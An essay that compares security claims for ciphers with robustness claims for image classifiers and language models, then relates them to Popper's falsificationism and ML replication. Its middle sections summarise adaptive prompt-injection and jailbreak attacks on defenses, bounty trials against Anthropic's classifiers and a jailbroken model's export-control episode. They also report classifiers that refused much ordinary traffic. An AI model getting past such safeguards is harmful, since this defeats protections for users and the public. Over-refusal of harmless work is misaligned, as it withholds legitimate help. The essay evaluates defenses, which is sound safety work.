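Cryptographers always limit the attacker's work, because the key exists and the only question is how hard it is to find. Robust accuracy instead depends on whether harmful changes exist, however hard they are to find. Suppose a defense leaves a harmful change for every picture, but finding one takes 2¹²⁸ operations. Its robust accuracy would be 0%, yet a cryptographer would call it secure. Defenses that hide gradients at most make harmful changes hard to find, but their designers rarely state how much work an attack should take. The designers can then object to the attacker's budget after the break, which leaves room for the disputes over threat models described earlier.

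Exhaustive search doesn't give a useful number to compare attacks against either. With a limit of 8/255, each of the 3,072 color values in a CIFAR-10 picture can take up to 17 levels, which gives about 2¹²⁵⁵⁷ altered pictures. An ordinary gradient attack on an undefended model succeeds after a handful of steps, so being faster than exhaustive search doesn't show that an attack is strong.

Aumasson's grades don't fit machine learning well because they measure how much computation an attack needs to recover the key. Nearly all published attacks on classifiers are practical to run, but they differ in how many pictures they fool. If computation were the only criterion, a defense would count as "broken" whether an attack lowered its robust accuracy from 60% to 59% or to 0%. Cryptographers also expect the attacker's advantage to be tiny, and no standards body would accept a cipher if attackers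 could recover its key a third of the time. An attacker could beat the best CIFAR-10 defense on the 2021 leaderboard on that share of pictures.

Researchers have not agreed on how serious it is when an attack lowers a defense's accuracy from 60% to 45%, and for a randomized defense the size of the drop may depend on whether the attacker can retry. They can still treat whether the published figure is wrong and whether anyone should stop using the defense as separate questions, as cryptographers did with the biclique attack. It would help to report the accuracy after different amounts of attack time, such as a minute, an hour and a day on one graphics card. If accuracy is still falling after a day, the final figure is probably too high.

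Designers could also leave a security margin. A team that wants to claim robustness to perturbations of up to 8/255 could test its model at 10/255 too, and claim only the accuracy measured there. This is a weaker safeguard than extra rounds in a cipher, because a better attack may work at every perturbation limit.

Kerckhoffs's principle is the hardest part of cryptanalysis to apply to machine learning, because most models have nothing that corresponds to a key. A company can keep its model's weights secret, but replacing them means retraining the model, which is slow and expensive. Changing a cipher key makes everything the attacker learned about the old key useless, but a retrained classifier often makes the same mistakes as the old one, because altered pictures that fool one model tend to fool others trained on similar data.

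## Judging what one jailbreak refutes

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model give output its safeguards are meant to prevent. There is no agreed limit on what attackers of a language model may do, like the one on pixel changes, and no formal definition of the "harmful" text they seek. The same jailbreak can refute one safety claim outright and hardly affect another, so what it shows depends on what the developer claimed.

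### Four kinds of safety claim

| Claim | What refutes it |
|---|---|
| The model never gives this output | One case |
| No single method unlocks a whole set of forbidden requests | One method that does |
| The attack success rate is below x | An estimate clearly above x |
| A jailbreak takes at least h hours of expert work | Timed trials in which experts need less |

(The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of targeted requests, on which an attack works by a stated criterion.)

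The top two rows are easy to confuse. Write Q for the set of forbidden requests, q for one of them and m for a method of attack. The two claims are then

$$\forall m \;\, \forall q \in Q: \; m \text{ fails on } q \qquad \text{and} \qquad \forall m \;\, \exists q \in Q: \; m \text{ fails on } q,$$

where ∃ means "there is". The claim on the left is false as soon as anyone gets an answer to any of the requests. The claim on the right can be true of a model that has answered every one of them for somebody, provided that no single method worked on them all.

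A developer can easily make a "never" claim about exact words true by adding a filter that deletes a certain sentence, but a translation of the sentence may still get through. A claim about the information itself is more useful and harder to judge. Rando and colleagues argue that the same information can take so many forms that it is hard even to test whether a model never gives it. They are answering the view that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial examples, because a model can refuse in every context to explain how to build explosives, while an image classifier has to keep recognizing guacamole in pictures that show it.

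A claim about an attack success rate has to specify which attacks it covers. If a developer measured a 5% success rate on a list of known prompts, a new prompt that works every time does not refute that figure, because the prompt was not on the list. If a critic tries the new prompt on enough requests, the results may refute the broader claim that attackers succeed less than 5% of the time.

### Twelve defenses tested on old attacks

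Many papers on language-model defenses measure the success rate of a list of old attacks but imply the broader claim. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested the twelve language-model defenses mentioned earlier, which are meant to stop jailbreaks or prompt injections (instructions hidden in text that a model reads). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defense and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

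Some of their results come from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model does office tasks while reading text that an attacker has tampered with. The table compares the benchmark's fixed attack with a search program that rewrote its most promising attempts up to 800 times per task.

| Defense | Model | Fixed attack | Search attack | Median tries before a success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
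| None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| MELON | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| None | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 | 72% |

The bottom row is the strongest evidence against the usual way of testing. The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense, so anyone who used it to test a defense on that model would have measured a 0% attack success rate, whatever the defense did.

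The new attacks refute the claim that these defenses stop an attacker who knows about them, though not the published figures for the old attacks. One of the twelve is circuit breakers, the defense discussed earlier whose designers reported that attacks in ordinary text succeeded on at most 7.5% of requests to one model. Nasr and colleagues also used ordinary text and succeeded on 100% of a standard set of harmful requests. (Their attacker could try repeatedly, which helps here as it does against a randomized defense.)

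They also held a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Both people and the search program attacked 29 combinations of task, model and defense. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the program succeeded on 69%. This comparison favors the people because it sets a single run of the program against everyone who tried. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the program. The 100% is still the right figure for judging a worst-case claim, since one successful attacker is enough to refute it.

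The competition also shows that a success rate means little when the attackers vary. On one task, 9.3% of submissions got past an undefended Gemini model, but 23.8% got past the same model with a filter called PromptGuard in front of it. A filter that only blocks text can hardly make an attack easier, so the difference probably arose because different people attacked the two versions, or because the same people had learned from one before trying the other.

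### A claim built to be tested

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published an unusually testable claim of the second kind, that no single method unlocks a whole set of forbidden requests. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a defense in *Constitutional Classifiers* that uses separate models to screen what the user writes and what Claude answers, and to block anything that looks dangerous. They trained these classifiers on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics, called a constitution.

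The claim is about universal jailbreaks, which reliably get detailed answers to the vast majority of forbidden questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues reason that an untrained person trying to make a chemical weapon would need help with many steps and could not tell whether an answer was right. Their most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six questions out of ten. If an attacker needs ten such answers and has a 60% chance of getting each, the chance of getting them all is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This is a cruder version of their own calculation, which also allows for partial answers. Both versions assume that the steps are independent, and an attacker who can retry a failed step with a different method will do better.

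They offered up to $15,000 for a method that answered ten chosen questions, and told participants how the system worked. An answer counted if it gave at least half as much relevant detail as a model without safeguards. About 183 people actively took part, for an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), and submitted 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions, and none answered more than five when the answers had to match the full detail of the model without safeguards.

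Yet the system answered each of the ten questions at the half-detail level in at least four reports, so a claim that it never answers them would have been false for all ten. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, because he thought a method that worked on only some of the questions would also show worrying gaps. He is right if a single answer can do serious harm. If the danger lies in a long process, the universal claim is more relevant, and the developer should explain why.

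One report did seem to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues excluded it because they found that a programming error had let users receive up to 128 more tokens (words or word fragments) after a classifier had flagged an answer. Excluding it is fair if the claim is about the classifiers. But anyone who relies on the whole system should count the report, because an attacker can exploit a failure in any part of it.

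The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so nobody could have sold it. A later version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. In February 2025, Anthropic let the public spend a week trying to get a system of this kind to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline, and paid the four $55,000 in total.

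That one method refutes the claim that no single method could get that system to answer all eight questions. Anthropic had made a weaker claim beforehand, that the classifiers might not prevent every universal jailbreak but that finding one should take far more effort.

### Counting queries and hours

Whether it does take more effort has to be measured. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran paid trials of four systems, again with eight questions. They call a jailbreak high-risk if it gets answers to more than five of the questions at half detail. In the table, a universal jailbreak gets answers to all eight.

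| System | Queries by attackers | High-risk jailbreaks | Per 100,000 queries | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Cheap classifier first, stronger one if needed | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The rates fall steadily, but the counts are small. If the final system were as easy to break as the earlier design, and the 14 jailbreaks found in the two trials had fallen at random among the queries, the final system would have had one or none of them about 15% of the time. The trials also differed in their payments and questions. These counts therefore do not establish that the final system is harder to break, though it may well be, since its designers had studied how people broke the earlier one.

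The absence of universal jailbreaks is even weaker evidence. Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system. By the same reasoning as for a randomized defense that survives 300 runs, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3 divided by 1,736, or one universal jailbreak every 580 hours. The public trial in 2025 produced one in 3,700 hours. A system with that rate would go 1,736 hours without a universal jailbreak 63% of the time, so finding none in that time could not show that the final system is stronger than the one the public broke.

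Such a result can mislead, as the third row of the table shows. No paid participant found a universal jailbreak for that system, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert testers outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Claims about hours have a further difficulty, which is whose hours to count. The person who found the one high-risk jailbreak in the final system took 30 hours. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this is the highest minimum time for any of their systems. But the fastest of 13 discoveries will usually be quicker than a single discovery, even if both systems are equally hard to break. The 30 hours also leave out everyone who tried and failed. A better estimate of the cost, if the chance of success per hour is constant, is

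$$\hat{h} = \frac{\text{hours spent by all attackers}}{\text{number of jailbreaks found}},$$

which gives 1,736 hours for a high-risk jailbreak of the final system. With only one success the estimate is very rough, but it measures what a crowd of attackers has to spend, whereas the 30 hours measure how long a successful one was at work.

The word "universal" is also used inconsistently. Sharma and colleagues' definition requires success on the vast majority of questions, but Cunningham and colleagues paraphrase it as "a majority of target queries". More than five questions out of eight is a majority, so the final system's one high-risk jailbreak might count as universal under that wording. A claim about universal jailbreaks should give the number of questions and the level of detail required in the answers.

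### When a program decides what is harmful

Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of answers, so researchers usually have another language model judge whether an attack succeeded. Rando and colleagues list several ways these judges go wrong. Many count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless. Attackers can fool a judge just as they fool other models. If a defense filters answers with a model similar to the judge, both may miss the same harmful text, which inflates the defense's score. Human judges have trouble too, because someone without expertise can't tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

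Small error rates matter most when the claimed success rate is low. Let s be the true success rate, a the share of failed attacks that the judge wrongly counts as successes, and b the share of successes that it misses. The measured rate is then

$$s(1-b) + (1-s)\,a.$$

Suppose an attack really succeeds 0.1% of the time, and the judge counts 1% of failures as successes and misses 10% of real successes. The measured rate is then about 1.1%, and eleven out of twelve reported successes are false alarms. No one can use that judge to test a claim that the rate is below 0.5%. Checking every reported success by hand removes the false alarms but doesn't recover the successes the judge missed.

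The trials of Constitutional Classifiers also had grading problems. In the bounty program, the highest-scoring reports mostly exploited the grading, for example with very long answers that gained points through sheer volume. When Sharma and colleagues reran a sample of the participants' prompts on a model without safeguards, the grader counted only about 16% as successful, probably because participants had altered the questions so much. The success rate with both classifiers was 0.5%, which is a smaller reduction from 16% than from 100%.

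In the public trial, the grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% on one question. Anthropic calculated that rerunning the grader would have changed 0.26% of all outcomes. A change that small would hardly affect an estimated rate, but when one success can refute a claim, the result may depend on a single grade. Anthropic therefore regraded the submissions of the two people who had passed the seventh question but not the eighth.

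### Jailbreaks that nobody can rerun

A saved jailbreak is often harder to check than a saved adversarial example. Many language models run only on the developer's servers, and Rando and colleagues note that developers update them without notice. If a published jailbreak fails a month later, it may never have worked, it may work only sometimes, or the developer may have blocked it. Repeated tries can rule out bad luck, as they can with a randomized defense, but they do not help if the model has changed.

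Claude Fable 5 is a recent example. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government imposed export controls on it, after learning that Amazon researchers had got past its safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. Because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, it withdrew the model for everyone. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company had trained a new classifier against the reported technique by the time the government lifted the controls on 30 June. When a classifier blocks a request, an older model answers it instead and the user gets a notice. Anyone who repeats the experiment on the public service is therefore testing a different system, and failing to reproduce the result would not be evidence that the Amazon researchers were wrong in June.

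Critics can make such disputes easier to settle by recording the date, the model version, the complete conversation and the number of failed tries. The developer also has to keep a copy of the old system so that an outside party can repeat the attack. For its public trial in 2025, Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week so that everyone attacked the same target.

### Sorting the claims about Fable 5

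The table sorts four of Anthropic's claims by whether the Amazon researchers' jailbreak refuted them. The claims come from *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on 12 June, and from Anthropic's later post.

| Claim | Kind | What a critic would still need |
|---|---|---|
| "No testers have yet been able to find a universal jailbreak" | No single method | The list of tasks a method has to unlock |
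| The safeguards "greatly reduce the likelihood" of misuse for cybersecurity | Rate | A number |
| The classifiers make jailbreaks "very costly and high-effort to produce" | Hours | A number of hours |
| The reported technique is now blocked "in over 99% of cases" | Rate | The prompts and the number of trials |

None of these four claims is that a jailbreak will never succeed. Anthropic wrote that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible at present and that testers would probably find a universal one eventually. The jailbreak therefore refuted none of the four. But only the last claim includes a figure that a critic could show to be wrong, and it covers a single technique. The top claim is about the past, so a universal jailbreak discovered in August would not make it false.

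Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak should not justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. It also said the government's letter gave no details of the concern, so outsiders can't tell whether officials wanted a model that nobody could jailbreak or saw something worse in this case. In Anthropic's own tests, weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could reproduce the one piece of attack code in the report. If those results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. This is a good argument, though it comes from the company whose product was at stake.

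Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much capability they add beyond existing tools, how many different tasks they work on, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find. Like Aumasson's grades for ciphers, such a score separates whether a safeguard failed from how urgently anyone needs to act. Anthropic classes the known jailbreaks of Fable 5 as minor because they reached only what it calls the safety margin, the probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway. A developer could explain away almost any jailbreak this way unless it had published in advance where the margin ends. Widening the margin also blocks more harmless requests, and The Decoder reported that the new filter rejects harmless programming tasks more often.

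### What a higher cost is worth

Developers who cannot rule out jailbreaks can still make them require more effort, and many of them regard this as real progress. Ciphers are secure in the same sense. Measurements support this view. On 10,000 generated prompts, Constitutional Classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The final system of Cunningham and colleagues refuses only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so the protection no longer makes the product nearly unusable. A jailbreak can also make the model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two jailbreaks to Claude Opus 4 on a difficult science test, its score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other.

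Nasr and colleagues set a stricter standard. They gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defense works at all, and they argue that a defense that can be broken in a day on a cluster of graphics processors is not comparable in security to a cipher. They accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but see hardly any progress in the worst case. They also worry that layers of secret safeguards keep outsiders from testing a system properly.

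Making jailbreaks harder to find is an improvement, but it protects less than the number of hours suggests, because once one person discovers a jailbreak, everyone else can copy the method. The 3,700 hours of the public trial would be about two years of full-time work for one person, but 339 people completed them in a week.

The protection therefore depends on how fast the developer reacts. If a universal jailbreak costs H hours and attackers together spend w hours a day, they find one about every H/w days. If the developer then needs d days to notice and block it, and the search starts again from the beginning, a working jailbreak exists for a share of the time equal to

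$$\frac{d}{H/w + d}.$$

At the pace of the public trial, H/w is seven days. A developer who blocks each jailbreak within a day is exposed about 13% of the time, and one who takes a month is exposed about 81% of the time. These figures are optimistic, because attackers who have found one jailbreak may find a variant much faster, and some will keep their discoveries secret. The developer cannot block jailbreaks of a model that people have downloaded, so the only protection is the effort needed to find the first one.

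## What the contrast means for falsificationism

Falsificationism is Popper's view that scientists cannot prove a general theory but make progress by trying to refute it. Popper asked for more than a single contrary observation, so breaking a defense with one altered picture is a less ideal example of refutation than it looks. Even a solid observation may leave it unclear which assumption is wrong.

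### What Popper required of a refutation

In *Falsifiability*, the fourth chapter of his *Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper separates whether a theory could be refuted from when scientists should treat it as refuted. A theory is falsifiable if it rules out some possible observations. But one report of such an observation is not enough to falsify it, because "non-reproducible single occurrences are of no significance to science". Scientists must first find an effect that others can reproduce, state it as a modest hypothesis, which Popper calls a falsifying hypothesis, and test that too. Unlike a blurry photograph of a dark bird, the hypothesis that black swans live on a certain river can refute the theory that all swans are white, because other people can go there and look.

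An adversarial example meets this standard if the model is deterministic and the critic has saved the picture. The falsifying hypothesis is that anyone who runs this model on this file will get a 0. A single run that returned a 7 would refute it, and the test takes seconds. Buchholz and Raidl object that Popper never spelled out what makes an effect reproducible, but there is little to spell out in this case. A jailbreak remembered from a conversation with a model that has since changed is more like the blurry photograph, because it may well have happened but nobody can check.

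### Probability claims need a rule

A failed replication usually concerns a claim about an average or a rate, and such claims do not strictly rule out any result. Popper discusses the claim that a coin is fair. A fair coin lands heads 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts, so such a run does not contradict the claim. Longer runs are less probable, but they do not contradict it either.

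Physicists nevertheless reject probability claims, and Popper thinks they do so by following a rule that treats extremely improbable results as ruled out. Logic does not supply this rule, so scientists have to decide to adopt it. Popper again relies on reproducibility, counting a deviation against a probability claim when people can produce it repeatedly. The molecules in a small volume of gas might all gather on one side for a moment, but a physicist who saw this could not make it happen again, and so could not tell whether the observation was a mistake.

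If an effect is as large as reported, three independent replications, each with 80% power, will all fail 0.8% of the time. If researchers have agreed to rule out any claim that gives the observed results less than a 1% chance, three failures out of three would require them to give up the claim that the effect is that large. They need to agree on the rule before they see the data, because otherwise each side can choose whichever threshold, or whichever of the SCORE project's 13 criteria, gives the answer it prefers.

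Randomized defenses need such a rule as well. Suppose designers claim that their defense misclassifies a certain altered picture on at most 1% of runs, and a critic counts 20 errors in 100 runs. If the claim is true, that could still happen by chance, but with a probability of less than one in a billion billion. The critic can also run it another 100 times a minute later and get about 20 errors again. This evidence has the same logic as a psychologist's evidence against an average effect, but repeating the test takes almost no effort.

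### Duhem's problem

The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem argued that nobody can test a physical hypothesis on its own. To derive a prediction from it, a researcher has to add auxiliary assumptions, for example that the equipment works. If the prediction fails, any of these assumptions may be at fault. Earp and Trafimow (2015), in *Replication, falsification, and the crisis of confidence in social psychology*, write T for the theory, A₁ to Aₙ for the auxiliary assumptions and O for the predicted observation:

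$$(T \land A_1 \land \dots \land A_n) \rightarrow O, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \neg O \;\rightarrow\; (\neg T \lor \neg A_1 \lor \dots \lor \neg A_n).$$

(The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not".)

In the 1960s, for example, psychologists found that people's attitudes did not predict their behavior. This seemed to refute the theory that attitudes guide what people do. But the studies also assumed that a check mark on a questionnaire showed a person's attitude. After the psychologist Martin Fishbein fixed a problem with how researchers measured attitudes, studies usually found strong correlations, at least between attitudes and intentions.

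A break also depends on auxiliary assumptions. To conclude from a wrong answer that a model is not robust on a certain picture of a 7, the critic has to assume that the altered picture is within the limit, that it still shows a 7, that the program is the defense the paper describes, and that it ran correctly. Any of these assumptions can be false. In the first attack on "ensemble everything everywhere", the altered pictures exceeded the limit, and Fort found the error by measuring them.

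This list is short, and critics can check most of it by examining files. Psychologists cannot complete their list, because almost any difference between two studies might matter. Earp and Trafimow explain that replicators therefore have to assume that none of the differences they haven't considered affects the result (*ceteris paribus*, or "all else equal"). If the original authors reject this assumption, the argument can turn into the experimenter's regress described earlier.

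A short calculation shows how much the list matters. Let t be the probability of the theory before the test and a the probability that all the auxiliary assumptions are true. If the prediction comes true only when the theory and all the assumptions are true, the probability of the theory after a failed prediction is

$$P(T \mid \neg O) = \frac{t(1-a)}{1-ta}.$$

The probabilities in the table are invented, and the assumptions are independent of each other.

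| Auxiliary assumptions | Probability that all are true | Probability of the theory after a failure, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Ten, each 95% probable | 60% | 29% |
| Four, each 95% probable | 81% | 16% |
| Four, each 99% probable | 96% | 4% |

It helps to make fewer assumptions, to check them and, where possible, to replace them with safer ones. In a well-known experiment, people walked more slowly after reading words associated with old age. The original researchers relied on students with stopwatches, while a replication that failed to find the effect used laser beams. Earp and Trafimow argue that the lasers make the replication more credible because they are less prone to human error. Similarly, a critic who measures the saved pictures with a separate script no longer has to trust the attack program.

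Earp and Trafimow show with an example that failed replications can still lower confidence in a finding. An admirer of the original researcher starts with odds of 50 to 1 that the finding is true. After ten failed replications of varying quality, the odds fall to 0.54 to 1, slightly against the finding, assuming the replications do not share a flaw. With the likelihood ratios guessed earlier for a reported break, a single break would bring someone equally confident in a defense down to even odds. If a separate script confirmed the saved pictures, the odds would be 20 to 1 against the defense.

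False assumptions can also make a theory look successful. *The need to consider auxiliary assumptions in preregistration practices* (2025) notes that a prediction may come true because an auxiliary assumption is false. Sabre's designers expected attacks on their defense to fail, and they did, but only because the attack code was faulty.

### Repairing a broken defense

After a break, designers can abandon the idea behind their defense, or blame a detail and fix it. Blaming a detail is sometimes correct. *Zooming in on what counts as core and auxiliary* (2024), a case study of theories of visual working memory, warns that researchers may wrongly reject a theory if they don't separate its core from its auxiliary assumptions.

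Popper accepted that a defender can protect any theory from refutation by adding an assumption, changing a definition, or questioning the experimenter's competence. He saw no logical error in this, so he proposed rules against it. A new assumption is acceptable only if the theory then rules out more than before. Changing a definition creates a new theory, which needs testing from the start. Someone who rejects a repeatable experiment has to answer it with another experiment, and a promise to explain the result later is not enough.

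The philosopher Imre Lakatos developed this into a theory of how research programs change over time. Buchholz and Raidl summarize his view that scientists protect the core of a program and revise the hypotheses around it. A revision is acceptable if it gives the theory more empirical content, but not if it only reinterprets the conflicting evidence. For example, when Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory of gravity and proposed an unseen planet. This gave observers a place to look, and they found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed, astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, but nobody found it, and Einstein later explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity. Proposing Vulcan was reasonable because observers could search for it, but continuing to believe in it after the searches had failed would have been a rescue of Newton's theory.

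Suppose a critic reduces a defense's accuracy from 90% to 20% with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. The table shows how three possible replies rate by Lakatos's standard.

| The designers' reply | What the new claim rules out | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "We claim 90% only against attacks other than yours." | Less than before | Rescue |
| "We have added a step that stops your attack." | The same as before, at most | No progress yet |
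| "A faulty step caused this. With the step removed, accuracy is 90% at 0.3 and 80% at 0.4." | More than before | Progress if the new figures survive new attacks |

No revision of Sabre got beyond the middle row. The reply in the top row narrows the threat model, which may be honest but gives up part of the original claim.

Lakatos also wrote that "There is no falsification before the emergence of a better theory." This is poor advice for someone who relies on a defense. Carlini broke Sabre without offering a better defense, but Sabre's accuracy figures were still wrong. The advice is more useful for a researcher choosing what to work on. On CIFAR-10, for example, ordinary adversarial training withstood attack better than the randomized defense that Sitawarin and colleagues built, and that comparison is a better reason to abandon the randomized defense than the attack alone would be.

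### What "our method beats the baseline" rules out

Most machine learning papers don't make claims about every possible input. *Design Principles for Falsifiable, Replicable and Reproducible Empirical ML Research* (Vranješ and Niggemann, 2024) notes that hypotheses about machine learning for software-controlled physical systems commonly compare a new method with an existing one (a baseline) or with a fixed threshold. It also warns that some studies don't make clear what result would prove them wrong.

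Suppose a paper reports that method A scored 84% and method B 82%, on average over five datasets. As a record of what happened, this could hardly be wrong unless there was a mistake in the experiment or the arithmetic. But most readers want to know which method will work better on their own data. If B wins on a sixth dataset, the authors can reply that they never claimed A would always win. If they claim that A usually wins, they have to say on which population of datasets. *Why We Must Rethink Empirical Research in Machine Learning* (Herrmann, Lange and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers generally have no clear definition of that population. Without one, nobody can say which results would be improbable if the claim were true, so Popper's rule for probability claims can't be applied.

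Herrmann and colleagues distinguish confirmatory research, which tests a hypothesis stated beforehand, from exploratory research, which looks for ideas worth testing. They argue that most empirical machine learning research passes for confirmatory but is exploratory. Researchers who compare methods have usually invented one of them, know it better than the others, and may choose datasets that suit it. If two equally good methods each win on half of all datasets, a researcher who tries 20 datasets has a 99.4% chance of finding at least five on which their own method wins, and could report only those five so that it appears to win every time.

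Later studies have often failed to confirm such advantages. Herrmann and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which an older type of neural network outperformed newer designs once researchers configured it properly. They also cite a 2019 review of clinical prediction that found no benefit of machine learning over logistic regression, a much older statistical method. In another study they cite, almost any method for predicting survival times could reach almost any rank, depending on choices such as the datasets and the measure of performance. Herrmann and colleagues selected these examples to illustrate a problem, so the examples don't show how common it is.

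They recommend neutral comparisons of existing methods, by people who know all the methods about equally well and have chosen the datasets in advance. Adding a significance test to a biased comparison helps little, because such tests assume a random sample from a defined population. They also want journals and conferences to accept exploratory work as exploratory, so that researchers have less reason to present it as a test.

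### Do neural networks learn by falsification?

Buchholz and Raidl see a different connection between Popper and machine learning. They argue that a neural network itself learns by something like falsification. At any point in training, the network's weights define a rule h that assigns a label to each input. The training program measures how wrong this rule is on n examples. With ℓ for the size of the error on one example, the average error is

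$$R_n(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(h(x_i), y_i\big).$$

The program then adjusts the weights, producing a new rule. According to Buchholz and Raidl, the new rule falsifies the old one if its average error is lower. Because the program averages over all the examples, one wrongly labeled example is unlikely to decide the outcome. They compare this to Popper's demand for a reproducible effect. They also note that training tends to produce rules with small weights. They regard such rules as simpler, and Popper preferred simple hypotheses because they are easier to refute.

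The comparison has limits, some of which they acknowledge. Popper wanted scientists to look for new evidence against their theories, but the network learns passively from the same examples throughout. Fitting a rule to those examples is not a severe test of the rule in Mayo's sense. Most training programs estimate the error from a small batch of examples at a time. They keep the adjusted weights even when the average error over all the examples has gone up, so a worse rule often replaces a better one. "Gradual fitting" therefore describes training better than "falsification".

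Buchholz and Raidl suggest deliberately confronting networks with new and difficult data. Adversarial training already does something similar, but usually with only one kind of attack, so a critic can still provide a harder test by using another kind.

Even if the paper is right about how networks learn, it does not follow that machine learning researchers are falsificationists. A network can improve by reducing its average error even if nobody tries to refute the paper's claims about it.

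### Which claims the account fits

An engineer might reply that results can be useful without being universal laws. If a new spam filter works better on a company's email, the company should use it, even if nobody can say where else it would work. Herrmann and colleagues agree that the engineering approach has brought great improvements, and they consider such work very valuable. Better performance is a good reason to use the filter, but it doesn't justify a vague claim about it. A claim doesn't have to be a law of nature to be testable. The company can check, for example, whether the filter lets through less than 1% of its spam next month.

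Popper's account fits claims with clear limits and definite predictions. It works best for worst-case claims about a particular model, because a single image that anyone can rerun through the model is enough to refute them. Claims about rates fit too, as long as the people making them have defined the population and agreed beforehand on what would count against them. When inventors compare their own method with others on datasets they chose, readers should treat the result as a suggestion for someone else to test.

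The account does not fit claims that something exists, such as the claim that some way of filtering out noise will make a classifier robust. One working filter would prove this claim, but no number of broken filters can refute it, because the next one might work. Designers whose defense has failed can always fall back on such a claim, and they may be right.

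## Why exaggerated robustness claims are easier to expose

Carlini changed one line of code to show that Sabre's accuracy figures were wrong. When three other researchers set out to show that papers on image search had exaggerated their average performance, they had to train thousands of networks. The designers of at least one method could still answer that the critics had used the wrong settings.

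### Image search from 2006 to 2019

Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, re-examined metric learning, which trains a network to turn each picture into a list of numbers so that pictures of the same thing get similar lists. A search engine can then return the pictures whose lists are closest to that of a user's photograph. One of the oldest training methods is the contrastive loss of 2006. Write d_p for the distance between two pictures of the same class and d_n for the distance between two pictures of different classes. The loss is

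$$L = [d_p - m_{\text{pos}}]_+ + [m_{\text{neg}} - d_n]_+,$$

where the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. The network pays a penalty when two pictures of the same class are further apart than m_pos, or when two pictures of different classes are closer than m_neg. By 2019, many papers were proposing new losses and reporting that they improved on this one by more than 100%.

Musgrave and colleagues found other explanations for these gains. A widely cited 2017 paper used a newer network than its competitors had. Before any metric learning, that network found a bird of the right species for 48.7% of pictures in CUB200, a standard collection of bird photographs, compared with 41.1% for the older network. The code for a 2019 paper froze part of the network during training, which added two points of accuracy according to its authors' notes, but the paper did not mention it. Most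 papers also had no separate data for choosing settings. Their authors checked accuracy on the test pictures during training and reported the best value.

The contrastive loss looked bad partly because of a poor implementation. Its low scores seem to go back to a 2016 paper whose code used only half as many pairs as there were pictures in each training batch. A batch of 32 pictures contains 496 pairs, of which that code would have used 16. Most later authors copied the low scores instead of running the old method themselves.

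To compare the methods fairly, Musgrave and colleagues gave all of them the same network, image processing and batch size. For each loss, a program searched for good settings in 50 rounds. In each round, it trained four networks, each with a different quarter of the training classes held out to measure accuracy. The researchers then trained ten times with the best settings and tested on classes not used in the search. The table shows the percentage of test images whose nearest neighbor was in the same class, with 95% intervals, for five of the 14 methods.

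| Method | Year | Birds (CUB200) | Cars (Cars196) | Products (SOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2006 | 68.13 ± 0.31 | 81.78 ± 0.43 | 73.12 ± 0.20 |
| ArcFace | 2019 | 67.50 ± 0.25 | 85.44 ± 0.28 | 76.20 ± 0.27 |
| MultiSimilarity with miner | 2019 | 67.73 ± 0.18 | 83.67 ± 0.34 | 75.09 ± 0.17 |
| SoftTriple | 2019 | 67.27 ± 0.39 | 84.49 ± 0.26 | 76.12 ± 0.17 |
| FastAP | 2019 | 63.17 ± 0.34 | 78.45 ± 0.52 | 72.59 ± 0.26 |

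On the bird pictures, the 2006 method does as well as any of the newer ones. On cars and products, ArcFace is three to four points better, a relative improvement of about 4%. This progress is far smaller than the doubling that papers had reported.

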